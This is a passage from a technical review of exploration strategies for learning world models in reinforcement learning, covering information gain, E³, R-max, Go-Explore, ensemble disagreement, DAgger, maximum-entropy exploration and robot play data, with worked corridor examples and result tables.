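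The loss was larger in worlds that concentrated a random agent's visits in a few states. Little and Sommer measured this state bias as the fraction by which the entropy of the long-run occupancy falls below its maximum. The bias is 0 for a flat corridor and about 0.50 for the sloping one with 11 squares. They describe the correlation between state bias and loss as strong but give no coefficient. The kinds of world also differed in size and in how far into the future an action mattered, so the correlation does not show how much of the loss was due to state bias.

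### Looking ten steps ahead

The greedy agent failed in Mazes because every action nearby could be familiar while the useful ones were several rooms away. Little and Sommer's remedy was value iteration, a standard way to plan by working backwards from the future. It starts with $V_0(s)=\max_a \text{PIG}(s,a)$ and repeats

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = \text{PIG}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s'), \qquad V_n(s)=\max_a Q_n(s,a).$$

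After ten rounds, an action's value reflects informative states up to ten steps away. The original study used a discount $\gamma$ of 1, and the published version, *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* (Little and Sommer, 2013), used 0.95.

Ten steps were enough even in Mazes, where the average trip between two rooms was usually longer. Little and Sommer suggest two reasons. Informative states tend to lie close together, so reaching one brings others within range. And because movement is unreliable, the agent has some chance of arriving within ten steps even when the average trip takes longer, which is enough for the planner to send it there.

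The count-based agent chose whichever action it expected to lead to the least visited state. It probably did poorly because it could keep using one familiar action to reach a rare state and never learn what its other actions do. It also looked only one step ahead. An agent that instead chose the least used action in each state did no better than random in any of the three kinds of world.

In Mazes, planning mattered more than the choice of information measure. Little and Sommer's planner did as well with an older measure, based on how much the model had changed at the last update, as it did with predicted gain. But when they kept predicted gain and replaced the planner with Q-learning, which estimates long-run value from past experience without a model, the agent performed much worse. In 1-2-3 Worlds, the choice of measure did affect performance.

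The better models were also more useful. Little and Sommer interrupted the agents at intervals and used each model to plan routes between states and ways to collect randomly placed rewards. The planner with predicted gain was the only practical method that was among the best on both tasks in all three kinds of world. The worlds were very small, though, and the planner's prior matched the process that had generated them. The amount of computation needed for predicted gain can also grow with the square of the number of states.

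### Finding the way with a faulty map

The agent has to plan its route with the same incomplete model that the trip is meant to improve, so errors in the model can prevent the trip. Suppose the agent has reached square 5 of the corridor and pushed outward three times. There is a 9% chance that all three pushes slipped inward. If they did, the estimate $(k+1)/(n+2)$ puts the probability of success at 0.2, and the model predicts that getting from square 5 to square 6 takes an average of 30 steps, when the true average is 7. A planner that looks ten steps ahead may then reject the trip. In that case the agent never makes the pushes that would correct the estimate, just as the self-confirming controller never tried a larger action.

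Little and Sommer measured how much an agent loses by planning with its own imperfect model. They compared it with an agent that planned its routes using the true dynamics but still had to learn its own model. The second agent did better only in Mazes, and its advantage was small compared with the advantage of planning over greedy or random behaviour. The second agent's advantage grew with the average distance between states, so an agent in a large environment could lose much more from an imperfect model than these agents did.

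### Treating the unknown as a destination

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduces E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm that plans without relying on the unreliable parts of the model. E³ treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It plans with a reduced model that contains only the known states and one extra state that represents all other states. Any transition out of the known states leads to this extra state.

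In a state that is not yet known, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least. In a known state, it makes two plans with the reduced model. One collects as much reward as possible without leaving the known region, and the other gives the best chance of leaving it within $T$ steps. The proof that one of these plans is always good enough is short. Let $U^*$ be the best possible return over $T$ steps and $G$ the largest return any single path can give. Suppose that the best policy, when confined to the known states, earns less than $U^*-\alpha$. The paths on which it leaves them must then contribute at least $\alpha$ to its average return. Since no path gives more than $G$, it follows that

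$$\Pr(\text{leaving the known states within } T \text{ steps}) \ge \frac{\alpha}{G}.$$

So if the agent cannot do well where it is, it can find a plan that has a reasonable chance of reaching something new.

If a square in the corridor counts as known after the agent has tried each push there 100 times, the 11 squares need 2,200 tries. When the agent slips back into a known square, it pushes outward until it returns to the unknown one, which adds about 4,900 steps. The total is roughly 7,100 steps, whereas an agent acting at random needs about 1.7 million to visit every square 200 times. If the corridor ends at square 20, the planning agent needs about 16,800 steps and the random one about 8 billion.

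The guarantee itself asks for far more data. With $N$ states and a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$, Kearns and Singh require a number of tries proportional to

$$\left(\frac{N\,T\,G}{\varepsilon}\right)^4.$$

With 11 states, $T=61$, $G=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about two quadrillion before the remaining factors are included. The result was historically important because the requirement grows as a polynomial, whereas earlier results for general environments guaranteed success only in the limit of unlimited experience. An agent that follows E³ may never build a complete model, because it stops exploring once the known states offer enough reward. To learn the dynamics everywhere, it would have to keep choosing the exploration plan.

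Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) simplified the method in *R-MAX*. Their agent starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the highest possible reward, and it corrects the model as observations come in. It makes one plan, for reward, which leads to untested actions because the model still gives them the highest reward. R-max also has a polynomial guarantee and covers some games against an opponent. According to Rao and Whiteson, however, it performs poorly in practice because its behaviour within each state is random until it has enough records to trust its estimates.

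### Going back before exploring

Both algorithms need a list of states short enough for the agent to visit each one many times. Go-Explore, a method for games and simulated robots, needs no dynamics model to return to a state it has reached. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the basic loop. The agent keeps an archive of situations it has reached, grouped into cells of similar ones, together with the actions that led to each. It picks a cell, returns there without random exploration, explores from that point and adds any new cells to the archive.

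In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that returning to a known state before exploring from it avoids two common failures. In detachment, the agent loses track of promising places it has found. In derailment, its own exploratory actions stop it from getting back to them. For example, if each action has a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one, the agent has about a 0.5% chance of completing a 50-step route without a random action.

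The clearest test of Go-Explore's coverage used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf and earned a reward only for success. A comparison agent used the same cells as Go-Explore and received a bonus for visiting those it had rarely visited. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration, it had found only a fraction of the cells and had never earned the reward. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, so it couldn't reach the states that depend on a grasp.

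Go-Explore had a large advantage in this test because it returned to a cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator. This is close to being able to jump, but only to places the agent has already reached. Without saved states, the agent could replay stored actions, but that works only if the environment is predictable. In the corridor, ten stored outward pushes lead straight to square 10 with probability $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%. The agent needs a policy that responds to slips, such as pushing outward until it arrives. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to cells using a learned policy, which can cope with randomness throughout training.

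### Planning towards disagreement

When states are images or lists of real numbers, an agent can no longer keep a table of the ones it knows. It can instead plan with an ensemble of dynamics models and head for states where their predictions differ. Because it looks for this disagreement along imagined routes, it can choose where to go before it has been there. With ordinary curiosity, an agent usually gets its reward after it has reached a surprising state, which by then is less surprising.

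Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, score each action by

$$u(s,a) = H\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\right) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H\big(p_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is model $k$'s prediction and $H$ is entropy. This is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones. If five models all give a coin even odds, both terms are one bit and the score is zero. If they give an untested lever probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of lighting the lamp, the score is 0.26 bits. The agent then searches for the route with the highest total score, and at each imagined step it draws one of the models at random to supply the next state.

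The test environment was a chain of 50 states with two actions, left and right. The actions were swapped in about half the states, chosen at random, so repeating one action would not take an agent far along the chain. The planner had tried every transition after about 15 episodes of 59 steps. Two methods that respond to novelty only after encountering it had tried 40% of the transitions after 60 episodes. Those two methods also optimized for reward, so the comparison is somewhat unequal.

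The swapped actions may help to explain why planning was so valuable here and so unimportant in Yu and colleagues' square world. In the square world, an agent could probably escape the attractor by pushing steadily in one direction. Repeating one action doesn't get an agent across the randomised chain, because it has to learn the right action for each state and then take those actions in order.

Shyam and colleagues also tested the same disagreement score with and without planning in imagination. In a U-shaped maze, the agent that planned reached the far end in 40 episodes, while the agents without planning had got about halfway by then. Yet none of the resulting models was good enough to plan tasks in that maze, even with larger networks and longer training, partly because small errors accumulate over long routes.

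Shyam and colleagues report another weakness of the planner on the chain. The planner adds up the scores along a route as if the agent would learn nothing on the way. A ten-step plan that alternates between two actions worth 0.26 bits each scores 2.6 bits, although each use of an action would reduce the value of its next use. The agent therefore sometimes plans to loop between two uncertain states when it could visit many different ones. Value iteration with predicted information gain has the same flaw.

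### From states to images

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to agents that see only images. Its method, Plan2Explore, uses the world model from Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and trains five small networks to predict a compressed version of the next image. The agent trains its exploring policy inside the world model, where the only reward is the disagreement between the five networks' predictions. It then follows the policy in the environment, records new data and retrains the world model, the networks and the policy.

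After 3.5 million steps without a task, the Plan2Explore agent received a reward function and trained a new policy inside its model, without collecting more experience. Across 20 control tasks it scored 564 on average, compared with 342 for an agent that had explored with random actions and 695 for Dreamer, which received the task's rewards throughout. Random exploration scored higher than Plan2Explore on four of the tasks, three of which involve spinning or turning an object with a finger.

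Sekar and colleagues ran additional comparisons on eight of the tasks. The table gives the averages over those eight, calculated from their individual scores.

| How the agent collected its data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, with task rewards | 702 |
| Planning towards disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 637 |
| Planning towards prediction error | 442 |
| Disagreement, looking only one step beyond stored states | 227 |
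| Random actions | 218 |
| Model-Based Active Exploration, adapted to images | 172 |

Disagreement without longer planning scored hardly better than random actions. Planning towards prediction error scored nearly twice as high, even though noise can easily make that signal misleading. As in Little and Sommer's Mazes, the ability to plan ahead seems to have mattered more than the choice of signal. The adapted method's low score is probably weak evidence about the original, which was designed for low-dimensional states. Each result comes from only three runs.

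The most direct evidence about coverage came from a simulated running robot called Cheetah. Dreamer collected its data while learning to run forward, and a model trained on those data was about as useless for running backward or flipping in either direction as one trained on data from random exploration. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four tasks. Its data were therefore broad enough to be useful, but Sekar and colleagues did not measure the model's error evenly across the state space. The method also depends on disagreement staying high along imagined routes through unfamiliar states, but Berger and colleagues later found that disagreement may not stay high in this family of models.

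### Exploring for visual world models

In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), Savov, Kazemi and colleagues applied directed exploration to a larger world model that generates video. They trained the model on random play from many platform games and then adapted it to three of them. For each of the three games, they collected 10,000 sessions of up to 700 frames in two ways, with random actions and with an exploring agent called AutoExplore. They tested the adapted models on play from another agent, which had learned to score well.

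AutoExplore rewards the agent according to its world model's uncertainty about the current frame. The model divides each image into patches and assigns probabilities to the possible contents of each. The reward is the average entropy of the most uncertain quarter of the patches, because the static background is easy to predict and including it would dilute the signal. With this reward alone, the agent learned to move forward and get past obstacles.

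The table compares the two models when they generated video step by step. Image quality is in decibels. Controllability is how many decibels worse a prediction gets when the model receives a random action instead of the real one, so a higher value means the model uses the action more.

| Game | Image quality, random data | Image quality, AutoExplore data | Controllability, random data | Controllability, AutoExplore data |
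|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.82 | 33.61 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.85 | 37.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.16 | 29.53 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

The gains in image quality correspond to a squared pixel error about a half to a fifth as large. In a study with 19 participants, clips from the AutoExplore model also got consistently higher ratings than clips from the random model.

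Some of the gain may come from drawing unfamiliar scenes better rather than predicting events better. Savov and colleagues also adapted the part of the model that turns compressed images back into pictures, and they report an adapted version only for the exploration data. The rise in controllability is therefore more informative about the dynamics, although poor images can lower that score too. Controllability rose only slightly on Super Mario Bros.

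AutoExplore plays the real game rather than planning inside its world model, and it receives its reward for frames it has already reached. The study therefore supports seeking out uncertainty but does not show that planning is necessary. The reward also doesn't distinguish between what the model hasn't learned and what is random, so the agent might get stuck in a game with unpredictable scenery. Comparing AutoExplore with Plan2Explore's approach in the same games would show how much the agent gains from planning ahead.

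*Learning to See through Action* (2026) applies the idea to robot vision, using a world model as a source of curiosity to guide a robot towards images that will improve its vision model. The main test uses images created separately from the robot's exploration, so the robot's choice of data cannot make the test easier.

### States that planning cannot reach, or cannot reach safely

An agent cannot reach some states however well it plans. Little and Sommer point out that an agent can control its movements precisely and still be cut off from a large part of its world. An agent that could jump would learn about that part, but planning would not help an agent that couldn't. Yu and colleagues' oracle dataset also includes unreachable places, so even a perfect explorer would have had some error on their test.

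An agent can also waste time trying to reach unreachable states. It never collects data from them, so disagreement about them never falls, and they remain attractive as long as the model predicts that some route leads there. Failed attempts do provide data about the route, so an agent that retrains on them should eventually learn that the route is blocked, though this could take many attempts if each one fails in a different way.

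Harmful states are a harder problem, because an agent may have to enter one to learn that it is harmful. The methods above tend to make this more likely by sending the agent toward the unknown. E³ treats all unknown states as a single destination, R-max initially assigns them the highest possible reward, and a planner that targets disagreement directs the agent to the states its data cover least. If the agent has never fallen off a table, these methods treat the edge like any other unexplored place. Go-Explore can undo a fall by restoring its simulator to an earlier state, which is impossible with a real robot.

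Even a known hazard limits what the agent can learn nearby. Suppose the corridor ends in a drop after square 10 instead of a wall. An agent on that square falls 55% of the time when it pushes outward. If it pushes only inward, it still falls 5% of the time, so its chance of collecting 100 records of the inward push without falling is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. Taking a different route to the square doesn't remove this risk, because the risk comes from acting on the square itself.

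An agent can reduce the danger if it has other information, such as a rule that forbids certain states or a reliable way to retreat. E⁴, a later relative of Kearns and Singh's algorithm, adds "escape" to exploring and exploiting so that the agent can respect safety constraints. Little and Sommer mention that in an environment where few states permit survival, an agent may do better to keep to a few states, even though its model of the rest will stay poor.

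## Should the data cover every state equally?

Even coverage is a sensible aim when nobody knows which states the model will have to predict later. For a single task, an agent usually does better with data from the states that good policies and its own current policy visit. The agent also needs more visits to learn an unpredictable transition than a predictable one.

### A guarantee for a model fitted once

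Ross and Bagnell proved a bound for an agent that collects one batch of data, fits a model to it and then plans with the model. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the batch that comes from each pair of state and action, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the occupancy of a policy $\pi$. The policy's mismatch factor is

$$c(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

Write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost of following $\pi$, with costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The planned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, for any other policy $\pi'$,

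$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,H\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}, \qquad H = \frac{\gamma\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average error on the batch, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's own error, and $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest step costs. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs lie between 0 and 1, $H$ is 90.

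The factor $c(\pi')$ is unavoidable, because no agent can expect to match a policy that spends its time where the data are missing. The factor $c(\hat\pi)$ is a bigger problem, because nobody knows the planned policy until the model exists, so the batch has to be adequate for every policy that might result.

The corridor with 11 squares and two kinds of push has 22 pairs of state and action. If the batch comes from a good policy, that policy has a mismatch factor of 1. But errors in the model could lead the planner to a policy that spends half its time on a pair with only 0.1% of the records. That policy's factor would be 500, and the average of the two factors would be about 250. With even data, every pair has 1/22 of the records, so no policy's factor can exceed 22. This is why Ross and Bagnell conclude that even data are often best for a model fitted once.

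The limit of 22 equals the number of pairs, so the guarantee gets weaker as the world gets larger. For the grid behind Yu and colleagues' oracle dataset, the limit would be about 35 million. More data can make up for this if the model class includes the true dynamics, because the model's error then shrinks towards zero. If the class is too simple to include them, some error always remains, and the mismatch factor multiplies it.

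### Half the data from the agent's own policy

Ross and Bagnell's alternative is a version of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that repeats the following steps:

1. Fit a model to all the data so far and plan a policy with it.
2. Collect half of the new data by running that policy.
3. Collect the other half from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, such as the flights of an expert pilot.
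4. Add both halves to the dataset and start again.

The factor $c(\hat\pi)$ then disappears from the bound. Let $E(d)$ be the model's average error when a distribution $d$ weights the pairs. The cost of the model's errors depends on how wrong it is where the two policies go, so it is at most $H$ times the average of $E(d_{\hat\pi})$ and $E(d_{\pi'})$. The definition of the mismatch factor gives $E(d_{\pi'}) \le c(\pi')\,E(\nu)$, and a mismatch factor is never below 1. Therefore

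$$\tfrac12\big[E(d_{\hat\pi}) + E(d_{\pi'})\big] \;\le\; c(\pi')\cdot\tfrac12\big[E(d_{\hat\pi}) + E(\nu)\big].$$

The last bracket, with its factor of one half, is the model's error on the new data from that round. In the corridor example, the multiplier drops to 1 from about 250.

Each model still has to predict data that its own policy has not yet collected. The proof handles this by averaging over many rounds, across which a suitable learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best single model in the class. The guarantee therefore applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to one chosen at random, but not necessarily to the last. If DAgger fails to find a good policy, either no model in the class fits the combined data well or the planner is poor.

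The equal split matters when the model class is too simple to fit all the data. If exploration data made up only a small part of the dataset, the best-fitting model could fit the agent's own data well but the exploration data poorly. The agent could then settle on a mediocre policy, much like the controller with the self-confirming model.

A good exploration distribution also reduces the amount of data needed. Leaving out constants and logarithms, DAgger needs $S^2A/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ transitions in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, compared with $S^2A/(\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ for the original R-max. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the R-max figure is 1,000 times larger. However, DAgger's figure assumes that someone can supply exploration data in which states appear about as often as a good policy would visit them, whereas R-max has to find those states itself.

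### The helicopter test

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. Covering all combinations of these evenly was infeasible, because even three values for each of the 25 variables would give about 847 billion combinations. They instead tried three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls.

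The first task was to hover in strong random disturbances. In one version, the controls acted after a delay, which the linear model could not represent. The agents collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. The second task was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inwards. For this task, the agents collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. Ross and Bagnell repeated every experiment 20 times.

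On every task and with every exploration distribution, DAgger beat the method that fits its model to a single batch of data. On each hovering task, the batch method did well with only one of the three distributions, while DAgger eventually did well with all of them. DAgger's hovering policy also outperformed the expert that supplied some of its data. The disturbances often pushed the helicopter far from the hovering position. The expert's linear model was less accurate that far away, while DAgger fitted its model to the states its own policy reached.

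An older method by Abbeel and Ng used the expert only in the first round and then relied on the agent's own flights. It improved at first but didn't reach DAgger's performance, and Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further expert data. Both halves of the dataset therefore seem to have been necessary. These results are about control costs, though, and none of the methods had to predict what the helicopter does in states far from both the expert's flights and the agent's.

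### Spreading visits as widely as possible

An agent that wants even coverage has to find a way of behaving that spreads its visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for the policy with the highest entropy of state occupancy. Their algorithm builds up a mixture of policies. In each round it:

1. estimates how often the current mixture visits each state;
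2. gives each state a reward of about $-\log d(s)$, which is high for rarely visited states;
3. plans the best policy for these rewards;
4. adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight.

To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. A policy that heads for the rarest state may rarely visit other states, but the mixture's coverage becomes steadily more even.

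The algorithm provably comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the highest entropy the agent could achieve. The guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to $|S|/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. With the constants included, this is about 2.4 million rounds for the 11-square corridor and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the result shows that the method works in principle more than it predicts how long it will take. Later research has looked for more efficient methods. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, compute the policy through repeated updates, without running each intermediate policy to estimate how often it visits each state. They tested this in grid worlds without randomness.

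High entropy doesn't guarantee that the agent visits every state. An agent that divides its time evenly over 99 of 100 equal cells and never enters the last one has only 0.014 bits less entropy than an agent that covers all 100 evenly. Hazan and colleagues mention an alternative that minimises the average of $\log(1/d_\pi(s))$ over all states. A single unvisited state makes this average infinite, so this objective penalises missing a state much more heavily. They can also replace the even target with any other distribution over states, such as one concentrated on the states that matter for a task.

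### Even states do not mean even actions

In the sloping corridor, an agent that pushes outward 90% of the time moves outward with probability $0.9\times0.55+0.1\times0.05=0.5$, as on a flat floor. Every square then gets the same share of visits, so the entropy of the visits is as high as possible. But after 30,000 steps, each square has about 2,455 records of the outward push and only 273 of the inward one.

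No policy can evenly cover all 22 pairs of square and push. The agent would have to choose both pushes equally often in every square, but then the slope would carry it back towards square 0. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) defines the entropy over pairs of state and action, so an agent maximizing it has to balance visiting the squares evenly against choosing the pushes evenly.

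The actions matter because a model can learn their effects only from data in which they vary. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* proves that, for a given distribution of states and actions, giving a model the action as well as the state cannot improve its predictions by more than $I(A;S'\mid S)$, the information that the action carries about the next state. That information is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a given state, as the self-confirming controller did.

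In the corridor, choosing the two pushes equally often gives about 0.24 bits of information per step. The policy that evens out visits to the squares gives only 0.08 bits, because it nearly always pushes outward. An agent that maximises state coverage can therefore collect less informative data about its actions.

### More visits where outcomes are random

Even if every pair matters equally, the most accurate model may not come from even data. Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes*, define the noise of a pair, apart from a scaling factor, as

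$$V(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\sqrt{p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)}.$$

A fair coin has a noise of 1, and a lever that always lights the same lamp has a noise of 0. After $T$ visits, the bound on the error in the pair's next-state probabilities has the form

$$\frac{V(s,a)}{\sqrt{T+1}} + \frac{S}{T+1},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states. The first term dominates after many visits unless the noise is zero. The second term falls much faster. It is there because an agent cannot tell after one or two visits whether an outcome is certain.

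Suppose one pair has ten times the noise of the others and the agent can distribute its visits freely. If we consider only the first term, visits proportional to $V^{2/3}$ minimize the average error and give the noisy pair 4.6 times as many visits as each of the others. Visits proportional to $V^2$ minimize the largest error and give it 100 times as many. In a world without randomness, such as Yu and colleagues' square, the first term is zero and even coverage minimizes the average of the second.

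This preference for noise differs from the noisy-television trap because another coin flip becomes less valuable as the estimated probability becomes more precise. But Tarbouriech and colleagues warn that an agent that minimises the largest error might still spend most of its time on one noisy, uninteresting state-action pair.

Minimizing the largest error, however, limits how much a policy planned with the model can lose, whatever the reward. If that error is at most $\epsilon$, the loss is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. A low average error gives no such guarantee, because the remaining error could be in the states that a new task leads to.

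Tarbouriech and colleagues derived an algorithm that minimises the bound directly, but it needs restrictive assumptions and works poorly with little data. They also proposed a simpler algorithm that maximises an entropy weighted towards noisier pairs. It explores almost evenly at first, because its noise estimates start out similar, and shifts towards noisy pairs as the estimates improve.

They first compared the visit distributions each method aims for by drawing a total of two million samples in those proportions. The table gives the average error of the resulting models.

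| Aim | Wheel with 5 states | River with 12 states |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.00100 | 0.0042 |
| Weighted entropy | 0.00051 | 0.0029 |
| Minimising the bound | 0.00051 | 0.0029 |

Because error falls with the square root of the number of samples, the unweighted method would need about four times as many samples on the wheel and twice as many on the river to match the weighted method. Only 5 of the wheel's 25 pairs are random, and one visit is enough to estimate each of the others correctly. When the agents had to learn by acting, weighted entropy did best in all the experiments. Tarbouriech and colleagues chose these worlds because their noise is high and unevenly spread, and the advantage should be smaller where noise is more uniform.

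### Learning from another agent's experience

If even coverage were all that mattered, it would make no difference who collected the data. Chen and colleagues tested this with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, counting versions with images and with exact states separately. Eighteen were control tasks such as running and balancing, eight involved a robot arm, and five were simple games. They compared three kinds of agent:

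- The active agent collects its own data.
- The passive agent has the active agent's complete buffer from the start and adds nothing to it.
- The tandem agent, like the second agent in the maze described earlier, trains on the active agent's batches in the same order.

In that maze, the passive agent also failed to reach the goal. The median cell on its final route had 54.5 visits in the buffer, compared with 650 for the active agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. Across the other tasks, agents that trained on another agent's data usually scored lower, and their models made larger errors on their own test episodes.

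Chen and colleagues attribute this to self-correction. An active agent visits the places where its model is too optimistic and records what happens there, but a passive or tandem agent never gets this evidence. In one test episode, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image of the ball near the goal when the ball was actually somewhere unfamiliar. On the four tasks Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the passive and tandem agents also persistently expected much more reward than they received.

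The agent's own data, though uneven, help here because they cover the states its policy visits. The experiment doesn't show that the active agent's model is better everywhere, because Chen and colleagues tested each model only on its own agent's episodes. The passive and tandem agents' models learned from the same transitions and might score just as well on an oracle dataset.

An accurate model also isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, tandem agents trained their own policies but used an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step. They did almost as well as the active agent on a hopping task, but much worse on a task with a four-legged robot. The model had been corrected for the active agent's mistakes, and the tandem agents may have made different ones.

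The passive agent's one advantage was that it could learn from successful episodes immediately, so it improved faster at first on some tasks. In the game Space Invaders, it needed no data of its own.

### Expert data and exploration data

Chen and colleagues split the active agent's buffer at its halfway point and treated the second half, collected when the agent was mostly trained, as expert data. Passive agents trained on this expert data generally did worse than those trained on the same amount of data drawn from the whole buffer. The models trained on expert data also made larger errors on test episodes, and these errors tended to grow during training. In the maze, which the active agent had mastered early, passive agents trained on only the first half eventually did better than those trained on the mixture, probably because the second half mostly repeated the same route.

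Chen and colleagues then used data from agents that explored with Plan2Explore's disagreement reward and ignored the task. These agents covered the maze much more evenly. Passive agents that trained on this data generally outperformed the exploring agents' own task policies, and on some tasks they matched the original active agent. On two hard tasks, running with a four-legged robot and picking up and placing an object, agents that trained only on exploration data scored far lower than those with task data. Many of the exploration episodes had nothing to do with the task.

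A mixed reward worked better on these hard tasks:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}}\,r_{\text{disagreement}}, \qquad w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}=1.$$

Combining the exploration reward with the task reward led the agent to explore mainly around the goal. The best exploration weight was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for both the maze and the pick-and-place task, so engineers have to tune the weight for each task. A weight of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the data were exploratory, because the two rewards have different scales.

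### How much of its own data does an agent need?

Chen and colleagues also let the passive agent collect 2,000 steps with its current policy at regular intervals. When this new data came to about 10% of the original buffer, the agent's performance generally recovered to the active agent's level. With only 1%, training became unstable on several tasks, and the agent sometimes did worse than with no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model adapted to each small batch and then overfitted the old data again before the next one arrived.

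An adaptive schedule needed less extra data. Every 5,000 steps, the agent compared its model's error on four test episodes with its error on stored ones. It collected another 2,000 steps only if the test error was more than 1.35 times the stored error. The added data averaged 5.67% of the original buffer, from none on two tasks to 20% on one where a robot arm reaches for a target.

The 5.67% does not include the test episodes. In the maze, where an episode lasts 500 steps, running four episodes at each of 200 checks takes about 400,000 steps, about seven times as many as the average agent added to its buffer. Chen and colleagues point out that the checks could be less frequent. The agent could presumably also train on the test episodes, which already come from its own policy.

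### When an agent explores too evenly

An agent without resets can get almost uniform coverage and still learn its task slowly. Yang (2025) calls this over-exploration in a Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Enhancing autonomy and efficiency in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" started at the centre of a square arena and had to learn to reach one corner. A model-based explorer called PEG, adapted to run without resets, covered the whole arena, but only 1.3% of its visits were to the starting and goal regions.

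Yang's method, MoReFree, keeps PEG's exploration but spends a fifth of its rounds going to the goal and then back to the start, exploring a little after each trip. It also gives these destinations more weight when the agent practises inside its model. The share of visits to the relevant regions rose to 6.1%. On the three hardest of eight tasks, MoReFree outperformed the adapted PEG by 45%, 13% and 36%. The two agents performed about equally well on easier tasks, where they collected similar amounts of relevant data.

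Too much focus on the task also hurt performance. On a pushing task, MoReFree did well when 20% or 50% of its rounds were about the task, but worse with 70% or 100%. Near-uniform exploration was still useful. The adapted PEG beat older methods on seven of the eight tasks, even though some of those methods had demonstrations or rewards from the environment. The older methods often stayed in a few places and never found the goal.

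The gains came from the extra practice as well as better data. Performance fell when Yang removed either the trips or the extra practice, because the agent needs the practice to complete the trips. The study also measured success at the tasks rather than model error. PEG's model may well have been more accurate across the arena as a whole.

### Robot play and human demonstrations

Real robots usually learn from human demonstrations, which mostly show success. In *PlayWorld* (2026), Yin, Mei and colleagues let a robot arm gather its own data. A vision-language model generates a task from the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object. The arm attempts the task using a second model, which turns images and instructions into movements. Small changes in an instruction's wording often change the robot's behavior, so the researchers vary the wording to get more varied data. The system can run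 for up to eight hours without supervision.

The table compares video models trained on different data and tested on more than 500 clips from over 20 robot policies. It gives LPIPS, a measure of the visual difference between predicted and real video, so lower numbers are better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
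| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, a model trained on robot play predicted successes only slightly better than one trained on demonstrations, but its error on missed grasps was 18% lower. The model trained on demonstrations often predicted that a grasp would work when it actually failed. Adding more demonstrations helped little, while adding more robot play kept improving the model up to 30 hours.

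The researchers next tested whether the models could predict how well 18 policies would perform on the real robot. Success rates inside the PlayWorld model correlated with the real ones at 0.88. The model that learned from human play did worst on this test, even though it had predicted most kinds of failure better than the demonstration model. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt when it differs too much from how the policies behave. The comparison may also favour robot play because the researchers collected 30 hours of it and only six hours of human data.

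Robot play covers a broad range of situations, but unevenly. Most recordings show very similar movements through free space, and important contacts are rare. Yin and colleagues addressed this during training by starting with scenes that resemble successful demonstrations and gradually adding less familiar ones, which further lowered the error on most kinds of contact. Training policies inside the resulting model raised their success rates on the real robot by up to 65%.

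### One task, many tasks or an unknown use

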